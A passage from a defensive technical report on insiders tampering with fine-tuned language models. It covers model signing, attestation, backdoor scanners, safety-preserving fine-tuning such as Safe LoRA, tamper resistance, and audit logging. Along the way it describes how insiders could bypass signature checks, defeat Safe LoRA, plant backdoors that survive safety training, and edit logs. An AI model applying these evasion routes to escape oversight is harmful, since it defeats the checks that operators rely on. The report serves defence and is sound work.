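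Compressed copies are a common gap in these checks, because many organizations run them to save memory, as University Hospital Bonn did in its pilot. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to recreate a file exactly from the original weights and compare the hashes. A developer's signature on the original therefore gives no assurance about a copy that somebody else compressed.

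Missing records cause much of this problem. Liu and Tsai recreated seven of eight compressed files for four Qwen collections after working out settings that the publisher had left out. A hospital can avoid having to work out these settings by compressing the approved original itself and signing the result. It should also run its safety tests on the compressed copy, because an attacker can design weights that make the model misbehave only after compression.

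### Model files that can run code

Some model files can contain code as well as numbers. The best-known such format, Python's pickle, can run code as soon as a program loads the file. That code might copy patient records or disable later checks, so the organization has to verify the file before loading it. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule an organization might enforce at this point.

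Hugging Face's Safetensors format stores weights without executable code, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. But a model's download page may also offer Python scripts, and running them brings back the risk of executing malicious code. Model-sharing sites also differ in their security checks. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face runs malware and pickle scans, while PyTorch Hub has no documented security measures.

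Scan results also need interpretation. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found that about 7 percent of the Hugging Face collections examined matched at least one rule in a common malware-scanning tool, but most matches indicated unusual file types rather than confirmed malware.

### Insiders who could get around the check

The table applies a complete signed manifest to the insiders from the background section.

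| Insider | What the check blocks | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Little, since users can't normally change model files | Misleading prompts; a private model on a laptop |
| Application administrator | Unapproved changes to a signed system prompt | Connecting the application to a server without the check |
| Machine-learning engineer | Replacing a file after approval | Hiding a backdoor before approval |
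| Server administrator | Overwriting stored weights | Switching off the check; replacing the public key; changing the model in memory |
| Outside contractor | Altering a delivery after the hospital signs it | Delivering a model that already has a backdoor |

The check fails if one person can both change the model and sign it. In a small hospital, the only machine-learning engineer may well hold the private key, and could retrain the model and sign the new weights with a valid signature.

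The check also fails if the person it should restrain can switch it off. When containers start, Sigstore's Kubernetes software checks only those with a certain label, so an administrator can avoid the check by leaving off the label. The hospital can add a rule that blocks unlabelled model servers, but a different person should administer that rule.

### Two signers and separate keys

Two-person signing requires valid signatures from two people before the server loads a model. In the simplest arrangement, there are two signature files and the server checks both. The engineer might sign to confirm which files came out of training, and a validator might sign to confirm that those files passed the tests. Sigstore protects its most important keys in a similar way. Five keyholders signed its root of trust in 2021, according to *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026).

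Two-person signing takes staff time, and a second signer has to be available for urgent fixes, even on weekends. It gives no protection if the two people collude, and little if the second signs without checking. In about a minute, the second signer can compare the hashes in the manifest with those in the test report to confirm that the manifest lists the weights that were tested.

A larger organization can have its security team keep the signing keys so that engineers never handle them. The team can store the keys in a dedicated device that signs on request but doesn't release them, and the OpenSSF tool supports a standard interface to such devices. The hospital has to buy and maintain the device, and it needs a way to introduce a new key if it loses the old one. The security team must also control the public key on the live server. Otherwise an administrator can replace it with their own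 and sign altered models with the matching private key.

Sigstore offers a way to sign models without long-lived keys. The signer logs in and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model, and a public log records the event so that the company can spot a rogue insider's signature (Sigstore, *Taming the Wild West of ML*). Security therefore depends on protecting the login account. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, points out that software published with a stolen login token can get the same registry signature as a genuine release. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that turned one stolen token into permanent signing access.

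### Hardware attestation

A server administrator may still be able to replace the checking program. Hardware attestation addresses this by moving part of the check into the processor. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software and signs the result with a key that the administrator can't normally extract. A separate machine, run by another team, compares the signed result with the approved hashes.

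Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* applies this to vendors' confidential weights, which a customer's server can use only after its software passes the comparison. Withholding the weights works less well when they are open, because an administrator who can't get the approved copy can download another. A hospital should instead withhold something the administrator can't download, such as the connection to patient records. The chat application should also send questions only to a server that has passed the comparison.

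Attestation requires processors and graphics cards that support it. Every software update changes the measurements, so someone has to approve the new ones before the service can resume. The tools are also immature. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the public demonstration of the confidential-weights standard used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

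Even when attestation works, it shows only which software started. If the approved inference server has a feature for loading adapters or a flaw that lets someone change its memory, the measurements will still match. Gan and Ghodsi's system has a similar limit because they consider only tampering before the weights reach the graphics card.

### Approved files can still be harmful

A valid signature shows only that a file is the one somebody approved. If an engineer plants a backdoor during fine-tuning and the model passes its tests, the approver will sign the backdoored model and the server will load it without an error. Google (2025) makes its assurance about signed models conditional on a trustworthy training system, and a malicious engineer violates that condition.

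Signing still helps after such an attack because the hospital can prove which version was running, return to an earlier signed version, and find out who approved the bad one.

Goh and colleagues propose that, before approval, a hospital's IT security team verify where the model came from and test it for backdoors, while a clinical governance committee oversees tests of its medical performance. They advise escalating a model that fails instead of just rejecting it, because a late failure may be a sign of a sophisticated attack. This is especially good advice for insider cases, since a quiet rejection would give the engineer another try.

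### Scanning for backdoors

Backdoor scanners try to find hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) introduced Microsoft's scanner, which relies on models' tendency to memorize the poisoned examples that created the backdoor. The scanner first prompts the model with the special markers that separate messages in a chat, which can make the model repeat some of those examples, including the trigger. It then picks out recurring phrases and tests whether each one dominates the model's attention and makes the reply unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

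Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. A backdoor that makes a bank's model write a different favourable summary for each of a broker's clients would be harder to find. If an insider edits the weights directly, there are no poisoned training examples for the model to repeat.

Organizations that fine-tune their own models can compare them with a clean original. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reviewed updates by reading a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed the weights. It caught a planted backdoor, which replaced web addresses with different ones, in 40 of 47 updates. When its instructions described the replacement as intended, it flagged only one. The engineer who made an update should therefore not write the instructions for reviewing it.

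Other methods look for statistical patterns in the weights. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarized each adapter in 20 numbers and trained a simple classifier on known good and bad adapters. The classifier made no mistakes on new adapters for three model families, but an insider's adapter might look different from those in the training set.

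Training settings can also skew the results of such methods. The test in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) at first flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model. The same adjustment may help with the problem Yang and colleagues had when they looked for unusually large values in poisoned adapters.

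*LoRAScan* (2026) checks prompts while the model runs, looking for spikes in an adapter's internal signals. The table gives the main results. Its figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

| Method | Backdoors caught | False alarms | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models (88%) | 0 of 13 clean models | The model memorized poisoned examples and gives a fixed reply |
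| Language model reading a summary of the changes | 40 of 47 updates (85%) | 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%) | A clean original and an honest description of the update |
| Classifier of adapter weights | All test adapters | None | New backdoors resemble known ones |
| Adjusted comparison of weight changes | All backdoored models in the test | 0 of 6 clean models | A clean original and clean fine-tuned models for comparison |
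| LoRAScan | 98.5% of prompts with a trigger | 3.4% of clean prompts | Triggers cause spikes in the adapter's signals |

Some of these samples are very small. Even if Microsoft's scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in five, it would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none in a sample of 13. Its tests also covered only models of up to 14 billion weights, far smaller than Bonn's pilot model.

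False alarms matter more for some uses than for others. If one update in 1,000 has a backdoor, only about one in 27 alarms from the language-model reviewer would be real. A bank with 24 updates a year could tolerate this because it would have to investigate a false alarm only about once every two years. LoRAScan's 3.4 percent false-alarm rate applies to every prompt, so at the hospital in the background section, which handles 648,000 requests a day, it would block about 22,000 legitimate ones daily. A scanner can also raise too many false alarms to be useful. The one in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) flagged all three backdoored models but also all five clean ones.

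Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried Microsoft's method on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorized poison (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). Their alternative trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal signals on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. It then ranks other prompts by how much the two models' signals still differ, and a person reads the top-ranked ones. One of their backdoored models quoted the villain Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, and prompts about Harry Potter ranked high. But the method needs test prompts reasonably close to the trigger. The researchers deliberately included a few such topics, whereas a hospital would have to guess which ones to include.

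If a contractor delivers a model and there is no clean original to compare it with, testers may have to rely on its answers alone. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each answer back to the model as the next prompt. This exposed a backdoor trigger in about 2 percent of rounds, with false alarms in 0.17 percent. Running many rounds could therefore reveal some backdoors, but the method found nothing in one of the six models.

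Scanners that search for triggers also can't find harmful behaviour that occurs without one. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) makes this point about models poisoned to write insecure code for every user. The same applies to a false claim that a model gives every doctor, so scanning can't replace targeted tests.

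## Fine-tuning methods that preserve safety training

Fine-tuning can cause a model to lose refusals, and signing the model doesn't restore them. Engineers can limit the loss by changing the training data, constraining the training or correcting the weights afterwards. Most of these methods need little compute compared with the fine-tuning, but some also undo part of what the model learned.

### How Safe LoRA corrects an adapter

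Many developers publish two versions of an open-weight model. The base version has learned only to continue text. The chat version has had further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract the base weights from the chat weights in each layer. The difference, *V*, serves as a safety direction because it records how safety training moved the weights:

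V = W_chat − W_base

The engineer fine-tunes the chat version in the usual way, which adds a correction ΔW to each adapted matrix (the product *BA* in the background section). Safe LoRA then works out how much of that correction lies along the safety direction. It does this with a projection matrix, *P*:

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Here Vᵀ is *V* with its rows and columns swapped, and the exponent −1 stands for a matrix inverse. Multiplying *P* by ΔW gives the projected correction, PΔW. A similarity score compares it with the original correction:

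similarity = ⟨ΔW, PΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ × ‖PΔW‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices. The denominator is the product of the matrices' sizes, where a matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A score of 1 means the whole correction lies along the safety direction, and a score near 0 means almost none of it does. If the score is below a threshold, τ, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with PΔW. Otherwise it leaves the correction unchanged, because projecting every layer would discard more of what the model has learned.

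### An example with two weights

Suppose a layer has only two weights. They are (1, 2) in the base version and (4, 6) in the chat version, so *V* is (3, 4). Fine-tuning changes the chat weights by (2, −1). To project this change, the program multiplies *V* by

(3 × 2 + 4 × (−1)) / (3² + 4²) = 2/25 = 0.08

which gives (0.24, 0.32). The similarity score is 0.18. Hsu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.35 in one experiment, and with that threshold Safe LoRA would replace the change. The layer would end up with the weights (4.24, 6.32) instead of (6, 5). A change of (2, 1) would score 0.89 and stay as it is.

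The score doesn't distinguish between moving forwards and backwards along the safety direction, a weakness that matters for insiders. A change of (−3, −4) scores a perfect 1, even though it returns the layer to its base weights and completely undoes the safety training. Full matrices have the same problem. Ordinary harmful training apparently doesn't reverse the safety changes in this way, since Safe LoRA worked well against it in experiments, but an engineer who knows the method could design an adapter that does. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may find ways around Safe LoRA.

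A faster formula, P = VVᵀ/‖V‖, avoids the inverse. On one graphics card it took 0.009 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for the exact formula. It isn't a true projection. In the two-weight example it gives (1.2, 1.6), which points in the right direction but is five times too long. Even so, it did slightly better than the exact formula in the paper's tests of both safety and general quality. If *V* is square and has no redundant columns, the exact formula should leave every correction unchanged, so its success in the tests must depend on details of the real matrices or on rounding.

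Safe LoRA needs both versions of the model because it subtracts the base version's weights from the chat version's. For a model the size of Merrow Bank's DeepSeek-V3, the two versions together take up about 1.3 terabytes at one byte per weight, though the program can load them from disk one layer at a time. If a developer publishes only the chat version, the engineer can fine-tune a copy of it on harmful examples and use that in place of the base version. Hsu and colleagues got almost the same results this way, but a hospital would have to create a harmful model and keep it secure.

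Besides safety, *V* includes differences between the chat and base versions in their ability to hold a conversation and follow instructions, so a correction can score well by improving those abilities.

### Safe LoRA's effect on safety and accuracy

In their most realistic test, Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples of dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase rose from 3.0 to 45.5 percent. Safe LoRA reduced it to 8.8 percent by replacing the corrections in about 11 percent of the adapted layers. This lowered the model's summary score only from 50.7 to 49.8 percent, compared with 34 percent before fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B was harder to protect. Safe LoRA had to replace about 35 percent of the corrections, and the share of harmful requests answered fell from 20.6 to 10.3 percent.

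Vishnubhotla and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada found a less favourable trade-off when they compared Safe LoRA with plain LoRA on harmless data. The table gives their results, in percentages, for the most accurate version from each method on school mathematics (GSM8K) and science questions (Science10k).

| Model and training data | Accuracy, plain LoRA | Accuracy, Safe LoRA | Harmful replies, plain LoRA | Harmful replies, Safe LoRA |
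|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, GSM8K | 35.8 | 32.7 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 68.5 | 67.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 4B, GSM8K | 72.8 | 79.1 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 8B, GSM8K | 76.8 | 81.6 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama 1B, Science10k | 55.4 | 47.4 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Llama 8B, Science10k | 74.1 | 69.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 4B, Science10k | 75.3 | 76.8 | 14.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 8B, Science10k | 77.7 | 75.9 | 5.7 | 9.7 |

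The tests also included two simpler question sets. Across all 16 combinations of model and data, Safe LoRA lowered accuracy in 11 and raised it in four. It reduced harmful replies in 11 and increased them in five. In some cases, an organization would have lost both accuracy and safety by using it.

Choosing the safest version instead of the most accurate one can reduce accuracy much more. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model trained on GSM8K, the safest Safe LoRA version gave harmful replies 2.5 percent of the time, but its accuracy was 49.7 percent. The model had scored 45.9 percent before fine-tuning, so this version lost most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

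### Adding safety examples to the training

The simplest alternative is SafeInstr, which adds harmful requests paired with good refusals to the training data. According to Hsu and colleagues, its developers found that adding such examples equal to 3 percent of the training data was enough to improve safety. For Merrow Bank's 2,000 loan files, that would be about 60 examples. The engineer needs no second model or special software.

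SafeInstr did badly in one of Hsu and colleagues' comparisons. After they trained Llama-2 on Alpaca's everyday instructions, the model failed to refuse 86.7 percent of harmful requests with plain LoRA, 80 percent with SafeInstr and 6.7 percent with Safe LoRA. However, they gave SafeInstr only ten safety examples among about 50,000 others, or 0.02 percent of the data. The result is a fair warning against using too few safety examples, but it is weak evidence of how well SafeInstr works with the recommended amount.

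The Lisa method alternates between training on safety examples and training on the task. A penalty reduces how far the weights move in each phase. The engineer needs a set of safety examples and a modified training program, and the safety phases take extra computing time.

### Constraining updates during training

AsFT uses the same kind of safety direction as Safe LoRA but applies it throughout training, whereas Safe LoRA cuts back weight updates only after training ends. AsFT penalizes updates that stray from that direction, so the model has a chance to learn the task in another way.

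SaLoRA needs a collection of harmful prompts. It runs them through the original model, then restricts the adapter so that its effects stay separate from the internal features the model uses on those prompts.

GuardSpace, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, uses a related restriction. Suppose every harmful prompt produced a signal of the form (x, 0). If the adapter received only the second number, it would have no effect on harmful prompts, whatever it learned from the task. GuardSpace calculates a projection that restricts the adapter's input in this way for real signals, which have thousands of numbers. It also freezes the parts of the original weights that respond most to harmful prompts. The protection depends on which harmful prompts the engineer collects, because the adapter may still affect signals from unfamiliar types of harmful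 request.

Zhang and colleagues report that when Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on GSM8K, an average of 3.6 percent of its replies were harmful with GuardSpace and 14.4 percent with AsFT. Accuracy was 28.0 percent with GuardSpace and 26.0 percent with AsFT.

### Comparisons between methods

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods with its own, WSR-Tune. WSR-Tune rewrites the weights in new coordinates that concentrate the information behind refusals in fewer numbers, then freezes the most important of these during training. Each cell of the table gives two percentages, first the average success rate of harmful requests, most of them disguised to get past refusals, and then accuracy on mathematics problems.

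| Method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8 / 41.2 | 9.3 / 12.1 | 3.6 / 67.3 | 5.4 / 69.8 |
| SafeInstr | 13.6 / 38.4 | 6.2 / 14.0 | 6.7 / 67.7 | 8.5 / 70.9 |
| Lisa | 10.0 / 14.4 | 3.5 / 11.3 | 4.2 / 70.9 | 3.0 / 65.3 |
| AsFT | 5.3 / 19.7 | 3.4 / 5.7 | 3.7 / 71.6 | 4.8 / 36.6 |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9 / 39.0 | 5.6 / 13.7 | 2.7 / 70.8 | 5.0 / 70.8 |

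Lisa and AsFT made the Llama models safer but often much less accurate. AsFT halved Llama-2's accuracy, and Lisa cut it by almost two thirds. SafeInstr kept accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, but harmful requests succeeded more often on Qwen and Gemma. WSR-Tune has the best overall balance of safety and accuracy, which is unsurprising because the team that developed it ran the comparison.

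Lisa and AsFT did less well in another 2026 comparison, *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026). Both methods barely improved on unprotected fine-tuning and did not carry over well from one family of models to another. The team ran its own versions of the methods, each only once, so some of the failures may come from the settings it used.

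The disagreement is typical of this research. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that even the original papers on SaLoRA and Safe LoRA differ in the layers adapted, the harmful questions tested and the judges used. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that a defence's success depends on the model and its previous safety training. A hospital can use the published results to choose which methods to try, but it still has to compare them on its own model and data.

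Methods that try to separate safety from everything else in the weights also face a deeper objection. Seth and colleagues cite research that found no clean separation between the changes that make a model safer and those that make it more capable. If the two overlap, protecting one will sometimes damage the other. The accuracy losses in both tables fit that explanation, although poorly chosen settings could also cause them.

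### Repairing a finished model

An organization may discover the damage only after training, or it may receive a fine-tuned model from a contractor without the training data. In either case, it can try to repair the weights.

SafeTune, the library that Seth and colleagues built, brings dozens of methods into one program with shared tests. It covers constrained retraining, training a model to unlearn harmful answers, activation steering and direct repair of the weights. The simplest repair adds a safety direction to the fine-tuned weights:

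W_repaired = W_tuned + αV

Here, *V* is the difference between a copy of the original model with extra safety training and the original. The engineer chooses the strength, α. The repair takes seconds, compared with hours for retraining.

Choosing α badly can ruin the model. Seth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between doctors and patients, which lowered its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 87.0 to 57.5 percent. With α at 0.2, the repair raised the rate to 72.0 percent and barely changed the model's score on medical exam questions. At full strength, in a separate run, the refusal rate was 13.5 percent and the exam score was 20.7 percent, worse than guessing. SafeMerge, which blends in safer weights only in layers that deviate from safe behavior, also reached a 72.0 percent refusal rate and had the best exam score.

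One of the test questions asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record. The fine-tuned model kept repeating a stock sentence about regulations, while the repaired model refused directly. But the repaired model's overall refusal rate was still 15 points below the original model's.

The team also trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, much as Merrow Bank did. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only four points, to 87.5 percent. But it refused none of the prompts that tried to provoke unfair lending, and 95.8 percent of its replies to them justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion. Repair and steering together raised general refusals to 97.5 percent, above the original level, but 83.3 percent of replies to the lending prompts still cited such traits, compared with 66.7 percent for the original model. A bank that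 tested only general refusals would have wrongly concluded that the repair had fully worked.

The lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so the test may have used only 24 prompts. If so, small differences between the versions could be due to chance, but a rate of 83.3 percent is unacceptable for a lender.

The Safety Direction Adapter needs less preparation. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, run harmful and harmless prompts through the original chat model and calculate the average difference in its internal signals. This gives a direction, *v*, of length 1, which the adapter strengthens in each patched matrix:

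W′ = W + λv(vᵀW)

If a layer's output has a component of 2 along *v* and λ is 0.2, the adapter increases that component to 2.4. For models with 1 to 2 billion weights, finding the direction takes one or two minutes on an older graphics card. The organization can then use the same adapter on every fine-tuned version of that model without the base weights or the training data.

Eight variants of a small Llama model scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the original chat model, and the adapter raised their scores by 8.5 points. Across four measures (safety, cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability), it recovered about 55 percent of the loss. The four Qwen variants had instead become much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Han and Takahashi found that improving safety in these models conflicted more sharply with avoiding needless refusals. They calculated the direction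 and tested the adapter on different prompts from the same collections, so the adapter may do worse on unfamiliar requests.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, offer a reason to take the direction from the original model. They patched a medical version of Llama-2 and tested it with an automated attack that searches for text that defeats refusals. The attack's success rate fell from 31 to 4 percent with the original model's direction, but only to 25 percent with the medical model's own. Their full method, SPECTRA, patches only the parts of a layer that are most active on harmful prompts, so it interferes less with ordinary requests.

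### What each method requires

| Method | When it acts | What staff need | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeInstr | When preparing data | Harmful requests with good refusals | A slightly larger training set |
| Lisa | During training | Safety examples; a modified training program | Extra training steps; often lower accuracy |
| AsFT | During training | Base and chat versions; a modified training program | Severe loss of accuracy on some models |
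| SaLoRA, GuardSpace | During training | Harmful prompts; a modified training program | Analysis of the model's signals beforehand |
| Safe LoRA | After training | Base and chat versions; the adapter | Seconds or minutes; sometimes lower accuracy |
| SafeTune's weight repairs | After training | The fine-tuned and original models, plus a safety-trained reference | Seconds per repair, plus tests to find the right strength |
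| Safety Direction Adapter | After training | The original chat model; harmful and harmless prompts | Minutes for each model family; possible needless refusals |

SafeTune's licence allows free use for research and audits but prohibits commercial exploitation, so a bank may have to buy a separate licence before using the program on a live model.

### Insiders who leave the protection out

These methods all help engineers who want to keep a model safe, but an insider who controls the training can use plain LoRA instead. The insider could also run Safe LoRA with the threshold set to zero. Because the similarity score is never negative, the program would then replace nothing, and the insider could truthfully report having used Safe LoRA.

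Repairs after training have the advantage that someone other than the engineer can apply them. At Merrow Bank, the operations team could apply Safe LoRA or the Safety Direction Adapter to every new version as part of the enforced change-approval process. This would work even if the engineer had forgotten the protection or left it out on purpose. The validators would then have to test the repaired files, since the repair changes the model. If the Safety Direction Adapter remains a separate file, a server administrator could stop loading it, or multiply it by a negative number so that it weakens refusals. Merging it into the weights before signing prevents this.

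Restoring a model's refusals won't reliably correct false information it has learned. For example, a question about a drug's maximum dose is an ordinary one that the model should answer, so a model that has learned the wrong dose may still give it after its refusals are restored.

Backdoors can also survive further safety training. Li and colleagues trained models on 440 examples, 20 of which taught the model to comply with harmful requests that began with a quotation from Shakespeare. They then tried to repair the models by training them to refuse 50 harmful requests. The backdoor's success rate fell from 56 to 6 percent in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, but rose from 82 to 88 percent in a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Both were chat versions and refused the same kinds of requests when the quotation was missing.

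### Tamper-resistant training by the developer

A developer could try to make a model hard for insiders to retrain for harmful purposes. In one approach to this tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights until the simulated attack works poorly. Another approach disrupts the internal signals that the model would need to give harmful answers.

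Researchers measure resistance to adversarial fine-tuning in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after processing a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that such fine-tuning can undo ordinary safety training within dozens of steps. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other teams attacked the same kinds of models, the longest resistance Casper and colleagues knew of was several hundred steps. Methods that resist for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

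A protection that fails after several hundred steps of harmful training would hardly delay an insider. A hospital that trains on 10,000 letters, in batches of 16 and with three passes through the data, runs 1,875 steps, so the harmful run could be shorter than the hospital's normal training. Models whose developers filtered dangerous material out of the original training data have resisted thousands of steps of harmful training, but Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

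Their review relies mostly on work up to 2025. Newer comparisons give little reason for more optimism. In Seth and colleagues' tests with harmless training data, TAR, a well-known tamper-resistant method, did barely better than no protection.

A model that resists fine-tuning also doesn't necessarily resist direct edits to its weights. Li and colleagues tested Vaccine, which trains a model to stay safe despite small disturbances to its internal signals. When they edited a Llama model's weights to make it misclassify news articles, Vaccine cut the attack's success rate from 40.0 to 9.5 percent. But it also reduced the model's normal accuracy from 32.3 to 12.6 percent, and in some other tests it made the attack more successful.

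Buyers have little information for comparing models on this point. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of adversarial fine-tuning before release. Even a model that passed such a test would offer no protection if an insider replaced it with another model.

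## Logs of use and of changes to the model

If an insider alters or replaces a model despite the organization's checks, the organization needs two kinds of log to find out who did it, when, and which answers the change affected. A usage log records prompts, replies and tool calls, which are the model's requests to other software, such as a request to open a patient's file. A change log records training jobs, adapter loads, edits to the system prompt and administrators' actions, such as switching off a filter.

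The log of use is much larger and more sensitive than the log of changes. The hospital in the background section sends its model about 648,000 requests a day, many of them probably about patients, but it might change the model only a few times a month. The EU's AI Act and the American HIPAA Security Rule both require logs, but neither treats the two kinds separately.

### The AI Act's six-month minimum

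The official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a database, so Merrow Bank has to work out which events are relevant for its credit assistant. Loading an adapter should count, since a new adapter may be a substantial modification. The article does not explicitly require a copy of every prompt and reply.

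Providers and deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's. Both duties cover only logs under the organization's control. An organization that runs its own model controls nearly all of them, while a customer of a hosted model may control few. Merrow is both provider and deployer, and as a bank it must keep the logs with the documents that EU financial law already requires.

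The Act may not cover everything an insider does. An engineer usually trains an adapter on a separate machine, where the logs don't come from the credit system. On a narrow reading of the Act, Merrow could comply with a log that starts when the adapter reaches the live server.

None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. The European Union's 2026 amendment did not change the wording of the three articles, but it postponed them, along with the other high-risk rules, until at least December 2027. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they predate the rules and have not changed, which could affect some public hospitals. A hospital chatbot that only rewords letters may not be high-risk, in which case the Act's log duties do not apply to it.

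### HIPAA's audit controls

The Security Rule of HIPAA, the American law that protects health information, covers electronic patient data held by hospitals, insurers and their contractors. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires these organizations to have "audit controls", meaning hardware, software or procedures that record and examine activity in any system that contains or uses such data. It also requires them to give each user a unique name or number, so hospital administrators can't share a login. Another provision in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires them to review audit logs and similar records regularly.

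A server that processes patients' letters clearly falls under the rule, but the rule does not specify what to log or how often to review the logs. *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017), guidance from the US health department (HHS), acknowledges this. It gives examples such as login attempts, users' commands, and the opening, editing and deletion of patient records. None of the examples concerns a model, so a hospital could follow them closely and still have no record of which adapter was running on a given day.

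HIPAA requires hospitals to keep written security policies, and records of any action that its security rule requires them to document, for six years (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). People often quote the same period for logs, but the rule does not name raw logs, so lawyers can disagree about whether they are included. The change log is small enough that keeping it for six years is an easy precaution, but keeping every conversation that long would be expensive and a much greater danger to patients' privacy.

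A more detailed rule is unlikely soon. HHS has moved its planned date for finishing amendments to the Security Rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists the work under "long term actions", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The current section on audit controls dates from 2003, and regulators last amended it in 2013.

### A record that identifies the model behind one reply

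Suppose Merrow's engineer loaded the second adapter on Friday 6 November 2026, and an applicant later disputes a decision made the following Monday. The record of the assistant's reply could look like this, with shortened hashes:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Record and time | No. 48,213; 9 November 2026, 10:42:07 |
| User and application | Loan officer 0417; credit assistant |
| Base weights | DeepSeek-V3; hash 9c41e07b |
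| Adapter | Hash 5fa2d816 |
| System prompt | Version 12; hash e3307a9d |
| Inference server | Software version and hash; sampling settings; random seed |
| Documents supplied | Loan application A-20931, second version |
| Tool calls | One credit-history lookup, permitted |
| Filter results | Request passed; reply passed |
| Prompt and reply | Text in a separate store, under the record's number |
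| Officer's decision | Accepted the suggested grade after 4 seconds |

The investigator searches the change log for the adapter's hash and finds that the engineer's account loaded it at 18:52 on Friday. The approval field is empty. The investigator can also use the hash to find every other assessment made with that adapter, so the bank can review those applicants too.

A hash identifies a file but can't recreate it, so Merrow also has to keep a copy of every adapter and system prompt it has used. The investigator can then run the application again with each adapter. The output may not match the original exactly, even with the same settings, because small rounding differences on the graphics cards can change a word. But if the grades repeatedly differ between the two adapters, the change of adapter is the likely cause.

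The inference server has to calculate these hashes from the files it loads. If it copies the label "credit assistant" from a settings file, the records from before and after that Friday will look the same. A server administrator could also modify the software to log the approved hash while running another adapter. The system that installs files should therefore keep its own change log on a different machine.

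Logs usually leave out what the person did with the answer. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI work together, records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough to comply with the Act, because many failures come from unclear responsibilities or weak oversight. This may read too much into Article 12, which is mainly about events in the system. The last row of the record would still be useful to Merrow, because an officer who accepts a one-page assessment after four seconds has probably not read it.

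### How a hash chain exposes a deleted entry

HHS warns that malevolent insiders can cover their tracks if nobody protects the logs. At Merrow, a server administrator who wanted to help the engineer could delete the line about Friday's adapter. A hash chain makes such deletions detectable by calculating a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

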